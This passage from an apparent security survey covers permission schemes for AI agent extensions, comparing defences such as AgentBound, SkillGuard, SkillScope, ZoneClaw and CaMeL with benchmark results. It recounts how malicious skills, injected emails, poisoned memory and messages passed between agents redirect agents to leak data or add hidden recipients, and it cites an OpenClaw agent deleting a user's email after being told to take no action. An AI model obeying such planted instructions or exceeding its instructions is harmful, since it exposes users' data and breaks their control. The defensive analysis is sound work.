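| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 45.1% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% |

Opus 4.6's total barely changed, but its rate for malicious skills and plugins fell from 54.0% on OpenClaw to 18.0% on SeClaw, while its rate for tampering with memory or settings rose from 10.0% to 31.7%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate for attacks through hostile documents rose from 58.0% to 71.0%. Niu and colleagues attribute the Gemini increase to SeClaw's more structured tools. On OpenClaw, the model wrote notifications as free text and often left out the credentials, while SeClaw's notification tool had a required field that the model filled with the real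 values.

The models date from early 2026 or slightly before, and the platform versions from March, so the percentages probably don't describe current products. Newer models may refuse more of the attacks that depend on persuading them. The plugin result should hold for any model on a platform that still loads plugins the same way.

A better model also doesn't reliably avoid hostile scripts. In the 20 tasks with a bundled script, the user asked the agent to run what looked like an ordinary tool, and the script collected keys as it started. On NemoClaw, the attack succeeded in 16 of the 20 tasks with Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.4, although Opus resisted attacks much better overall. Running the script in a sandbox would help, because the harness could start it with no keys to collect.

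### Instructions outside the sandbox

In 60 of SafeClawArena's 100 attacks through skills and plugins, the harm came from what the skill's instructions led the agent to do. Isolating code does not address these attacks. If the invoice skill's instructions directed the agent to email the accounts to a stranger, even a perfect sandbox around the script would not stop the email, and a sandbox around the agent would allow it because the agent is permitted to use mail.

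The model may still refuse. In one SafeClawArena task, a backup skill contained a false claim that an earlier security check had approved showing passwords in full. On OpenClaw, Opus 4.6 recognised the deception and refused, while GPT-5.1-Codex and Gemini 3 Flash displayed the passwords.

A confined script can also pass instructions to the agent in its output. The invoice script must return at least a message that it has finished, and the model reads whatever it returns. IronClaw filters hostile text, but according to Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, such filters offer no guarantees. They also find that NemoClaw has no mechanism for separating instructions from data. They based their ratings on the systems' designs rather than on tests, and Qu also worked on SafeClawArena, so the two studies are not fully independent.

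Qu and colleagues also point out that a sandbox, like a browser's permissions, cannot prevent misuse of the access it grants. If the invoice copier had to email reminders to suppliers, its sandbox would need to allow email, and a compromised copier could then email out a copy of the accounts.

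## Giving each extension its own permissions

The skill format already has a field that looks like a list of permissions. An author can name the tools a skill uses in a line called allowed-tools near the top of SKILL.md. The Agent Skills specification describes these tools as "pre-approved to run" and labels the field experimental, with support that may vary between agents. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, called the specification "quite heavily under-specified" and cited this field as an example.

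A harness can therefore enforce the list as a limit, use it to skip requests for the user's approval, or ignore it. If the invoice skill listed only the tool for reading files, a harness that enforced the list would stop the skill from sending mail. A harness that used the list as approval would let the agent read files without asking, but would handle requests to send mail under its usual rules.

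*Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 36 agent systems, describes automatic approval in Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. In Copilot CLI's documented example, an image-conversion skill can pre-approve the shell, so an approval meant for one conversion script also covers every other command. Claude Code's approvals last only for the turn in which the agent invokes the skill, but the skill's instructions can stay in the model's context afterwards. A skill's author can also use Claude Code's disallowed-tools field to remove tools for that turn, but a malicious author has no reason to do so.

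If a harness treats allowed-tools as approval, a longer list gives an extension more freedom, and leaving the list out only makes the extension less convenient to use. A permission scheme must instead state what each extension may do and forbid everything else. It must also track which extension is behind each action, because the operating system identifies only the bookkeeper's account. Finally, it must check every action at a single point that no extension can bypass, which is the complete mediation that Saltzer and Schroeder called for.

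An action is much easier to trace to an extension's code than to its instructions. A script can run as a separate process with its own identity, but a skill's instructions only lead the model to issue a tool call, and that call looks the same whichever text prompted it.

### A manifest for the invoice copier

The invoice copier's needs fit in a few lines:

```
name: invoice-copier
purpose: copy dates and totals from supplier invoices
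permissions:
  read files:   the Invoices folder only
  change files: the invoice spreadsheet only
everything else: deny
```

The last line matters most because, if the harness enforced it, the number of undeclared actions the skill can take would fall from 11 to 0, and the number of leak paths from 12 to 0. The bookkeeper could also compare two permissions with the skill's purpose in a few seconds, and would notice if a third one involved mail.

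### AgentBound: a container for each MCP server

In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) applied Android's approach to MCP servers. To choose the permissions, they collected 16 uses of AI agents from research papers and matched each to the Android permissions it would need. They dropped permissions that make sense only on a phone and added some that desktop programs need, such as running commands and reading environment variables.

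A server's manifest lists only general permissions, such as reading files. When the server first runs, the user narrows each one, for instance to read-only access to the invoice folder. If the agent requests a kind of access not in the manifest, AgentBound stops the run. A developer whose server always contacts the same address can list it in the manifest, but access that changes between runs needs the user's consent each time.

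AgentBound starts each server in its own container with no access, then adds what the manifest and the user both allow. It attaches only the allowed folders, passes in only the allowed environment variables, and sets the container's firewall to block every address that is not allowed. Because each container holds one server, AgentBound can match every action it checks to a server, and the server's code can reach files and addresses only through the container. This holds as long as the container software has no flaws. Control over devices such as the camera is less precise, since a container gets either the whole device or none of it.

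Few servers come with a manifest, so the team built a tool that writes one from a server's source code and documentation. One model drafts five versions and a stronger model merges them. Among 296 of the most popular MCP servers, 83.1% needed to connect to the network, 79.6% to read environment variables and 74.1% to read files. General permissions would barely separate a safe server from a dangerous one, so the protection comes from limiting each server to specific folders and addresses.

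Bühler and colleagues sent 96 of the generated manifests to the servers' developers, who accepted 17, rejected four and were still discussing another four. The other 71 received no reply. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is the 17 accepted manifests out of the 21 that were either accepted or rejected. Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The tool agreed with them on 787 of 816 permissions and on the whole manifest for 28 servers. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the tool had left out a permission that the researchers thought the server needed.

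To test AgentBound, the team wrote a server that steals the key a user needs to log in to other machines. The theft succeeded without AgentBound. When AgentBound blocked the server's network access, the server could read the key but not send it. When AgentBound limited its file access, the server could not read the key at all. The team then ran 14 malicious servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped eight, failed to stop five, and could stop only some of the attacks that the remaining server combined.

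The attacks it stopped all tried to reach a file, program or address outside the server's permissions. One attack it missed came from a clock server whose tool description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made with another server's tool. The clock server itself did nothing its manifest forbade.

The tool generated the manifests for four of the 14 servers from their harmless originals. If it had read the malicious versions instead, it might have listed the attacker's address as one the server needed. So if nobody has checked a server's code, someone still needs to review its generated manifest.

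Containers slow servers down too little to be a serious drawback. Starting a server in its container took about 90 to 430 milliseconds longer than starting it normally. After that, each operation took on average 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on a Linux machine.

### SkillGuard: a check before each tool call

A container around a server does not restrict a skill's instructions, because the agent carries them out with its own tools. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the permission check just before the tool call. The system runs as hooks, so the harness needs no changes. Hostile plugin updates exploited the same mechanism.

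SkillGuard loads a set of default permissions when a session starts, then adds the permissions in a skill's manifest when the agent loads that skill. Each entry names a type of action and marks it as allowed, forbidden or requiring the user's confirmation. It can also set conditions, such as keeping the action inside the working folder. Before each tool call, SkillGuard translates the call into one of these types and looks for an entry that covers it. If it finds none, it blocks the call or asks the user.

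Shell commands are harder to check because a single command can read files, install software and contact a server. SkillGuard has a second model read the command and any script it would run, and list the permissions they need. If that analysis fails, SkillGuard blocks the command. In one of the team's examples, a skill for editing Word documents contained an added instruction to run a backup script. SkillGuard blocked the script because it would have uploaded the document, and the skill's manifest did not include permission to send data to the web. This check is weaker than a container's restrictions because a model can misread a script.

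SkillGuard records which manifest each permission came from. However, the check that Pan and colleagues describe looks for the permission anywhere in the session, without establishing which skill prompted the call. If the bookkeeper used the invoice skill and a mail skill in the same session, an instruction in the invoice skill to send mail would pass, because the mail skill had declared that permission.

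The team tested SkillGuard on 50 cases from Skill-Inject, each with a contextual and an obvious version of the attack. Two researchers wrote the manifests from the original, harmless versions of the skills. The table shows successful attacks and completed user tasks without SkillGuard and then with it.

| Agent and model | Contextual attacks | Obvious attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
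| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 to 27 of 50 | 28 to 18 of 50 | 39 to 39 of 42 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 12 to 3 of 50 | 24 to 7 of 50 | 40 to 32 of 41 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 to 1 of 50 | 3 to 2 of 50 | 29 to 29 of 41 |
| All | 35.3% to 20.7% | 36.7% to 18.0% | 87.1% to 80.6% |

SkillGuard thus prevented nearly half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The experiment automatically approved every request for a permission that the manifest declared, so careful users might block more attacks. It also favored SkillGuard, because the manifests described legitimate skills. Someone who publishes a malicious skill also writes its manifest, and can declare whatever permissions the attack needs.

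The agents used an average of 24.7% more tokens, the units in which companies charge for model use. Claude Code's average run time fell from 338 to 193 seconds because it tended to stop after a refusal, while Codex CLI's rose from 190 to 365 seconds because it tended to make a new plan.

### An email assistant that needs mail and the network

Some of the attacks that got past SkillGuard used only permissions that the skill needed. In one, the added instruction had an email skill forward every message in the inbox to an outside address "for monitoring". The manifest allowed the skill to send data to an outside service because the skill needed that permission to send ordinary mail.

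Suppose the bookkeeper installs an assistant that answers suppliers' questions about payments. An honest author might write this manifest:

```
name: supplier-mail
purpose: answer suppliers' questions about payments
permissions:
  read mail:  the whole inbox
  send mail:  any address
  network:    the firm's mail provider only
everything else: deny
```

The assistant needs each of these permissions, but together they are enough to send the firm's mail to a stranger. Counting as before, there is one store (the mailbox) and one channel (outgoing mail), so there is only one leak path, and the assistant needs that path for its work.

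OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a guide from a software security foundation, recommends that manifests name specific web domains instead of simply allowing or denying network access. Pan and colleagues suggest the same improvement to their own system. The network line above follows that advice, and it would stop the assistant from uploading the inbox to an unknown server. It would not stop the assistant from emailing a stranger, because that email would go through the firm's provider, just as mail to suppliers does.

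Conditions on the mail itself would help more. The manifest could let the assistant reply only to people who have written to the firm, or send only a few messages an hour. The manifest already withholds permission to delete mail, which can matter even without an attack. OWASP cites the case of Summer Yue of Meta, who asked OpenClaw to review an inbox without taking any action, but the agent deleted a large volume of email before the process ended.

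Even so, a reply that meets every condition could give one supplier another supplier's prices. Pan and colleagues found a similar case in a document skill, where the hostile instruction was to replace politically sensitive words. The agent needed only permission to read and write the file, which any edit requires. A manifest can limit recipients and actions, but it cannot be used to check whether a given sentence belongs in a document.

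### SkillScope: whether the task needs the action

An author writes a manifest once, but the bookkeeper's requests change each day, so *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares each action with the user's current request. The paper describes a published skill that records a user's working sessions and draws a chart of them. The skill also had the agent send the report to an outside recipient on Telegram and collect details about the computer. A user who asked only to see the chart had not requested either action, although sending the report could be right for a user who wanted to share it.

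Their definition covers sensitive actions, such as reading private data, sending data out, running commands or making lasting changes. For an action *a* and a user's request *p*:

over-privileged(*a*, *p*) = sensitive(*a*) and [not authorised(*a*, *p*) or unnecessary(*a*, *p*)]

If the bookkeeper asks the email assistant to summarise the week's mail, sending a message is over-privileged because the request did not authorise it. If the bookkeeper asks it to send a reminder to a late supplier, the assistant may do so but may not add a hidden recipient.

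SkillScope maps the actions in a skill's instructions and code and flags those that don't seem to fit the skill's description. It then writes requests that should lead an agent to take each flagged action. To test whether an action is necessary, it runs the request twice, once with the original skill and once with the action removed, and a model judges whether the second run still gave the user what they wanted.

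The researchers tested SkillScope on 200 skills they had labelled by hand, half of them over-privileged. It found 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged six of the others. Among 68,312 published skills, it flagged 6,590 (9.6%) as over-privileged, and a manual check of 300 of these confirmed about 94%. The excess privileges came more often from a skill's instructions (5,541 skills) than from its code (1,498), with 449 skills counted in both groups. The 9.6% share is far higher than any careful estimate of malicious skills because it includes skills by honest authors that do more than users ask.

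SkillScope then rewrites the skill, adding a condition before each excess action. For example, the agent would send the chart only if the user had asked to share it. Where a script mixes necessary and unnecessary work, SkillScope splits it into parts that the agent can run separately. In the test, over-privileged actions occurred in 54 cases, down from 472, and Wu and colleagues report that the rewritten skills still completed the legitimate tasks. The whole process used about 47,000 tokens per skill, and a marketplace would need to run it only once per version.

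However, SkillScope writes its conditions into SKILL.md, so the model decides whether they apply, and nothing outside the model blocks an action that violates them. In some of the remaining cases, the agent missed the condition among the surrounding text. An attacker who misled the model with a hostile email might also get it to ignore the condition. SkillScope is therefore stronger evidence that excess privilege can be found than that it can be prevented.

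### When each part of the agent checks separately

OpenClaw's history shows why a permission scheme needs a single checking point. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts OpenClaw's security advisories by the part of the program at fault. Its February 2026 snapshot contained 190 advisories, and by mid-April there were 470.

| Part of OpenClaw | February | April |
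|---|---|---|
| Connections to the gateway | 40 | 121 |
| Links to messaging services | 35 | 119 |
| Rules for approving commands | 46 | 77 |
| Passing the model's requests to tools | 40 | 69 |
| Container sandbox | 17 | 39 |
| Distribution of plugins and skills | 7 | 28 |
| Text that the model reads | 5 | 11 |
| Other | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 190 | 470 |

Each part of OpenClaw accounted for less than a quarter of the first 190 advisories, because many parts had their own code for deciding whom to trust. OpenClaw had separate code for each of 15 messaging services, and 13 advisories arose because that code identified permitted senders by a name the senders could change instead of a fixed account number. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a single shared check would have prevented all 13. OpenClaw applied its command rules to the text of a command, but the shell could interpret the same text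 differently. The developers fixed three bypasses of this kind separately in late February.

The flaws in three advisories, each rated moderate or high, could also be combined to let an outsider run code on the user's machine. They involved which address OpenClaw would connect to and who could change the command approvals. Each component handled its own part of the request, and none covered the whole route from the model's tool call to the command that ran. Fixing one component would still have left other combinations possible.

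Most of these flaws did not involve extensions, but a permission scheme for extensions would depend on the same components. In Deep Agents and Hermes, Xia and colleagues found a way around the rules for file tools through the shell, the reverse of the gap that Wang and colleagues found in OpenClaw. A manifest that forbids the invoice skill to open the payroll folder does little if the skill can have the agent open it from the shell.

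Suwansathit and colleagues recommend that every request carry a record of its origin, and that OpenClaw check this record at the boundaries between components. OpenClaw has done this in one place, by labeling the origin of messages from other agent sessions, which it used to store as if the user had typed them. Labeling skill files too would help the harness identify the extension behind an action. The labels would not always identify it with certainty, because a model that has read a skill and three emails can draw on all of them for a single tool call.

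### Who writes the manifest

An extension's author knows best what it needs but may not be honest about it. OWASP warns of skills that declare no network access while their scripts contact an outside server. Enforcing the declared permissions blocks that connection, but it doesn't stop an author from requesting too much. Even honest authors have a reason to do so, because a missing permission leads to complaints from users, while an unnecessary one usually goes unnoticed. Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues found that most browser extensions request more permissions than they use.

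Independent reviewers would have less reason to request excessive permissions, but they are slow. The two researchers on the AgentBound team each spent eight hours on 24 manifests, or about 20 minutes per server. At that pace, one person working full-time would need about 16 years to review the 98,380 skills that Liu and colleagues collected, not counting updates. Generating manifests automatically and having people review the riskiest ones seems more practical. OWASP also recommends running an extension in a sandbox before publication and comparing what it does with what it declares.

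The manifest should not determine an extension's permissions on its own, no matter who writes it. Xia and colleagues recommend treating a skill's declaration as a request and leaving the decision to the harness and its operator's policy. The bookkeeper's firm could then forbid all extensions from sending mail outside the firm, and no skill's manifest could override that rule.

### Approval fatigue

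Users still have to make some decisions, and people who see many requests start to approve them without reading. Most of the Android users in Felt and colleagues' study ignored the permissions when they installed an app, and an agent can ask much more often, because a single task may involve dozens of actions. In the skills that Pan and colleagues analysed, just over half of the permissions were of the kind that SkillGuard asks the user about. A typical manifest in their tests had 7.4 entries, so about four might each produce a request.

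Products have responded by asking users for approval less often. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes approvals that depend on the type of tool, with an option labelled "Yes, don't ask again". On its Pro, Max and Team plans, Anthropic now starts Claude Code sessions in auto mode, where a classifier can approve actions without asking the user. Users may read the remaining requests more carefully, but these approvals apply to the agent's tool calls whichever extension prompted them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also applies the current permission mode before it checks its list of allowed tools, so leaving a tool off the list does not block it in the mode that bypasses permissions.

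A harness can ask for permission less often without asking for such broad permission. When a user approves an action for the rest of a session, SkillGuard keeps the original conditions, so permission to write in the invoice folder does not extend to other folders. AgentBound ties permission to a choice the user has to make anyway, such as which folder to use. The harness could then interrupt the user only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting files or writing to a new recipient.

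It is unknown how much users' answers would add. One tester gave all the consent in the AgentBound experiments, the SkillGuard experiments approved declared permissions automatically, and SkillScope does not ask users anything.

### What users lose

Codex CLI completed eight fewer of its 41 tasks with SkillGuard. Pan and colleagues attribute the drop to legitimate steps that the manifests did not cover. AgentBound would have a similar problem, because it blocks anything a manifest leaves out. If a supplier started sending scanned invoices, for example, an unrestricted agent might install a program to read text from images and continue, whereas the confined invoice copier would fail. After a few such failures, the bookkeeper might turn the checks off.

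Some developers who reviewed AgentBound's manifests suggested separating required permissions from optional ones. The invoice copier could then start with its two permissions and request another when the first scan arrived. This works well for an extension with a narrow job, because it rarely needs extra permissions and the user can understand each request. A general office assistant would either request permissions constantly or need a manifest so broad that it prevented very little.

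## Dividing the agent's powers between separate parts

When one agent reads the invoice skill and also has the mail tool, the harness has to work out for each message whether the skill prompted it. Dividing the agent makes this easier because one part can read the skill while only another part, which never reads it, has the mail tool.

### The instruction-or-data dilemma

To carry out the steps in the invoice skill, the agent has to treat the skill's text as instructions, so the skill's author can direct every tool the agent has.

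Some designs avoid relying on the model's judgement by working out the agent's actions in advance from the user's request. Schmotz and colleagues point out that skills break this approach, because people install them so that the agent will take steps the request did not mention.

The dilemma is hardest when a single agent reads the skill and holds all the tools. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent instead started a helper agent, gave it the skill's text, and let it only read the invoice folder and write to the spreadsheet. The helper could treat every line of the skill as an instruction, but if it tried to follow one to email the accounts to a stranger, it would fail because it has no way to send mail. This division limits the harm a skill's text can cause, roughly as a sandbox does for its code.

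How well this separation works depends on who chooses the helper's tools and what the main agent does with the helper's reply. A hostile skill could have the helper return a sentence meant to steer the main agent, which still has access to the mailbox.

### A reader and an actor

*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) divides an email agent into a reader and an actor. The reader opens the emails, and its only tool stores a summary. The actor can send mail but receives only the stored summary, which has fixed fields for the sender, subject, gist and any action items. A hostile email may fool the reader, but the reader cannot send mail.

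They tested the design with attacks from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge in which people tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. They ran 22,899 distinct attacks against an ordinary OpenClaw agent using the model GPT-5 mini, and 649 (2.8%) succeeded. They then repeated those 649 against three defended versions:

| Set-up | Successful attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no defence | 649 | 100% |
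| One agent that puts emails into the fixed fields | 92 | 14.2% |
| Reader and actor, free-form summary | 2 | 0.3% |
| Reader and actor, fixed fields | 0 | 0% |

The first row is 100% because the researchers selected attacks that had already worked. Some of these would probably have failed on a second attempt even without a defence. But that would lower every row and does not explain the drop from 92% to 2%, so dividing the tools clearly mattered more than formatting the summary.

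The zero is only partly reassuring, because 63.7% of the summaries still contained material from the attack. The actor did not act on that material, but the attacks were not written to survive a summary. Cheng and Tsao acknowledge that the design would weaken if an attacker learned to put a working instruction into one of the fields. The field for action items seems a likely target.

All the attacks in the experiment came from emails, so it does not cover malicious extensions. A hostile skill loaded by the reader could at worst produce a false summary, but one loaded by the actor could send mail. A native OpenClaw plugin would bypass the division because it runs inside the program that enforces it.

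### Rules that survive the summary

*ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) criticizes Cheng and Tsao's design because a summary can remove an attacker's persuasive wording and still pass on the attacker's claim. For example, if a supplier's email says that the firm now copies all payment notices to a certain address, an accurate summary will include that rule, and the actor may take it for the firm's own procedure.

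Ma and colleagues tested this with attacks that work through an agent's memory. The agent reads a false claim during one task and saves it, then acts on it in a later session, when the attacker is no longer involved. The table shows how often each kind of attack succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 30 trials.

| What the planted claim made the agent do | No defence | Reader and actor | ZoneClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
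| Add a hidden recipient to emails | 21 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy chat messages to another destination | 28 | 22 | 0 |
| Consult a false source instead of the official one | 30 | 21 | 0 |
| Trust a seller's claim in a marketplace | 18 | 16 | 0 |
| Total of 120 | 97 | 60 | 0 |

The results support the criticism for chat messages, where a false routing rule usually got through, but not for email, where only one attack in 30 succeeded. Cheng and Tsao built their design for email. Ma and colleagues also had to adapt it to an agent with long-term memory, and they were comparing it with a design of their own.

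ZoneClaw lets an agent remember outside claims without acting on them. An observer reads outside content and writes what it learns into an untrusted file. A gatekeeper can move a claim into trusted memory only after checking it against the user's written policy and facts the agent already trusts. The parts that plan and carry out tasks never read the untrusted file. With ZoneClaw, the agent completed the user's task in 114 of 120 trials. ZoneClaw also resisted two attacks designed by people who knew how it worked, in 15 trials each.

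The gatekeeper is a model, so it could make a wrong decision. ZoneClaw also assumes that the agent's own components are uncompromised and that its memory starts out clean. A malicious skill could bypass the gatekeeper if it had a script that could write to the trusted memory file.

### Helpers with learned permissions

Many harnesses let an agent hand parts of a task to subagents and choose which tools and files each one gets. Agents often grant access that a subagent doesn't need. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) reports that when Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, assigned files and folders to subagents, only 35.4% of the permissions it granted were needed.

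The researchers' remedy is to train models on examples made from skills. A good skill sets out a procedure, and each step implies which tools and files it needs. The team had one model turn skills into practice tasks with step-by-step procedures. A teacher agent then carried out the tasks, giving each subagent the permissions its step required. The model that wrote the tasks also judged the results, and the team kept 2,871 of 4,413 examples. They then removed the procedures from these examples and trained two Qwen models on them, so that the models would learn to infer permissions from the task alone.

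Results on ClawArena-Team, a benchmark for managing subagents, improved for both models:

| Measure | Larger model, before and after | Smaller model, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of tool permissions | 59.9% to 73.3% | 48.1% to 57.3% |
| Precision of file and folder permissions | 35.4% to 59.5% | 21.7% to 43.9% |
| Tasks completed | 45.0% to 56.6% | 38.8% to 45.0% |

In one task, a subagent had to compare two satellite images. The untrained model gave it the whole image folder and three tools, while the trained model gave it three files and one tool.

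Even after training, roughly a quarter of the larger model's tool permissions and two fifths of its file permissions were unnecessary. Precision also accounts only for unnecessary permissions, so an agent could score well even if the work failed because it withheld a file the subagent needed. The completion rate reflects some of those failures, but also tasks that failed for other reasons. *From Procedures to Permissions* cites a separate benchmark, AuthBench, on which coding agents often granted unnecessary permissions and withheld necessary ones.

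Permissions that belong to a step rather than a skill can be narrower than those in the skill's manifest. One subagent could read the bookkeeper's invoices, and another could write the totals to the spreadsheet without access to the invoice folder.

The method relies on the skill's procedure to determine what the work requires, so it assumes the skill's author is honest. If the invoice skill listed "upload a backup" as its last step, the work would appear to need network access. The main tests included no malicious skills. Reading a malicious skill before choosing permissions may lead an agent to grant too many, so it would be safer to set the limits from the bookkeeper's request before any model reads the skill.

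### CaMeL

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, applies the same precaution to the agent's plan. Google DeepMind published it in 2025, building on Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a short program that calls the tools. A quarantined model reads outside text and returns values from it, but has no access to tools. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program.

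Suppose the bookkeeper asks the email assistant to tell Supplier A when the firm paid the invoice mentioned in A's latest email. The privileged model might write this plan, simplified here:

```
mail   = latest email from Supplier A
number = ask the quarantined model for the invoice number in mail
date   = look up the payment date for number
send to Supplier A: "We paid invoice [number] on [date]."
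```

The privileged model writes all four lines before anything opens the email. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, that instruction may change the quarantined model's output, but the output can only supply a value for the second line. The plan has one sending step, and the bookkeeper supplied its recipient.

The value can still be wrong. Supplier A could trick the quarantined model into returning the number of Supplier B's invoice, and the assistant would then tell A when the firm paid B. To address this, CaMeL tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The tag on the payment date for B's invoice would allow only the firm and B to read it, so a policy on outgoing mail could stop the message to A.

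CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but unlike Hardy's tokens, they stay with a piece of data and limit where it can go.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes programs in which CaMeL's tracking fails to tag a value because the program did not take a particular branch. For example, a plan might set a reply to "no", then change it to "yes" if a private email mentions a lawsuit. If the email doesn't mention one, the reply stays "no" and may carry no tag from the email, even though it reveals that the email doesn't mention a lawsuit.

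### The email assistant under information-flow rules

Information-flow control tags data and checks the tags before each action. For the email assistant, it enforces a rule that the manifest could not specify. The assistant may read the whole inbox and use the network, but it may send text from an email only to people who can already read that email. Sending the text to anyone else requires the bookkeeper's approval.

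When a reply draws on several emails, only people who can read all of them can read the reply. If the assistant combines an email from Supplier A with one from Supplier B, the calculation is:

{firm, A} ∩ {firm, B} = {firm}

The symbol ∩ keeps only the names that appear in both sets, so the reply may not leave the firm without approval.

| What the assistant tries to send | Who may already read it | Recipient | Result |
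|---|---|---|---|
| An answer based on A's email | The firm and A | A | Sent |
| An answer that also uses B's prices | The firm | A | Held |
| A's email, to an address the email supplied | The firm and A | A stranger | Held |
| Part of the inbox, in a request to an unknown website | The firm | Anyone | Held |

The second row is the case that no condition in the manifest prevented, where one supplier received another's prices. The assistant still has the one leak path it needs for its work, but that path now leads only to people who have already seen the information. The rule does not check whether a reply is true, so a misleading email from A could still lead the assistant to tell A something false.

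*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) describes a looser rule. It permits a message if the recipients are allowed to read its contents or if the decision to send it came from a trusted source, such as the user's request. The bookkeeper could then forward A's email to the firm's accountant without a second approval. But the rule could also let through the reply with the wrong invoice number, because the bookkeeper did ask for a message to A.

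Some products already include such rules. Microsoft's version, FIDES, marks data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced it in May as an experimental part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. By default, FIDES treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public, which leaves a large gap. If the developer forgot to label the tool that reads the inbox, the rule in the table would not block anything.

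Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes similar experimental support in GitHub Copilot CLI, along with labels that GitHub's MCP server adds to its results. A separate gateway can add labels for servers that don't supply them, but someone has to write a labelling function and a policy for each tool.

### What the restrictions cost

Fixing a plan in advance works badly when the next step depends on what the agent reads. If the bookkeeper asks the assistant to deal with whatever suppliers requested that morning, no model can write the plan without first seeing the requests. CaMeL's planner also needs the format of each tool's output before it sees any, so developers have to document those formats.

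According to Kolluri and colleagues, CaMeL, FIDES and similar designs reduced task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) reported in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark. With its policies turned off, FIDES's extra machinery lowered completion by 6.3% compared with a basic agent.

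Later tests suggest that CaMeL's effect on task completion depends heavily on the model. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on 97 AgentDojo tasks without any attacks, and it completed 49. In at least 22 of the 48 failures, the plan itself did not do what the user had asked. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, October 2026) tested CaMeL in systems of several agents doing industrial maintenance tasks. Completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

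Kolluri and colleagues think such comparisons overstate how much the protections hinder agents. The protected agents had to finish without any human approval, while the unprotected ones took risky actions that a real product would have asked the user about. Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the policies into account when it plans. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text. If an email lists ten jobs, the bookkeeper can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. Prudentia completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES without human help, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall. Vouching for the email also gives its author more influence over the agent, so the bookkeeper would have to read it carefully.

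CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks a plan for forbidden sequences of steps before the plan starts. If a firm required the bookkeeper's confirmation before any change to a supplier's bank details, CaMeLoT would reject a plan that omitted the confirmation. It then describes the fault to the planning model, which can try again. In a test with seven deliberately unsafe plans, CaMeLoT rejected all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one, though the researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL cannot easily express. CaMeLoT could check 22 of CaMeL's own 28 policies in advance. The other six depended on facts known only while the plan runs, such as who currently has access to a file.

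### When one agent's data becomes another's orders

Giving each skill or step its own agent creates a new weakness, because the agents have to communicate. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent had to get information about job applicants from a database agent and have a notification agent send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers added a database entry containing an instruction to email the information to an outside address.

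The database agent and the coordinator both followed their plans, but the coordinator's message to the notification agent included the summary, which contained the hostile instruction. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, and its planning model added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the outsider. The attack succeeded even though each agent had protected itself correctly.

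Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that in any such system with at least two agents and one untrusted source, untrusted text can change the plan for some request. They assume only that agents can pass on what their tools return and use it in later calls.

The fix was to divide each message between agents into two channels. One carries instructions, which the receiving agent's planner reads. The other carries values, which the planner can refer to by name but cannot read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In the bookkeeper example, the totals from an invoice helper would travel in the second channel, so a sentence hidden among them could not become an instruction to the agent with access to the mailbox.

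The team tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with two channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the benefit came from protecting each agent, and the second channel stopped the few attacks that remained. It lowered completion on the maintenance tasks by only a further 3.2 points on average. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack unaided, so the benchmark cannot measure any benefit for that model. However, the benchmark's attacks were fixed in advance, and a determined attacker would adapt.

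### Dishonest tools

CaMeL and FIDES protect an agent from malicious data, but they assume its tools are trustworthy. Kolluri and colleagues state that such designs trust the tools' code, and Costa and colleagues also trust the tools' descriptions. A malicious extension can break either assumption.

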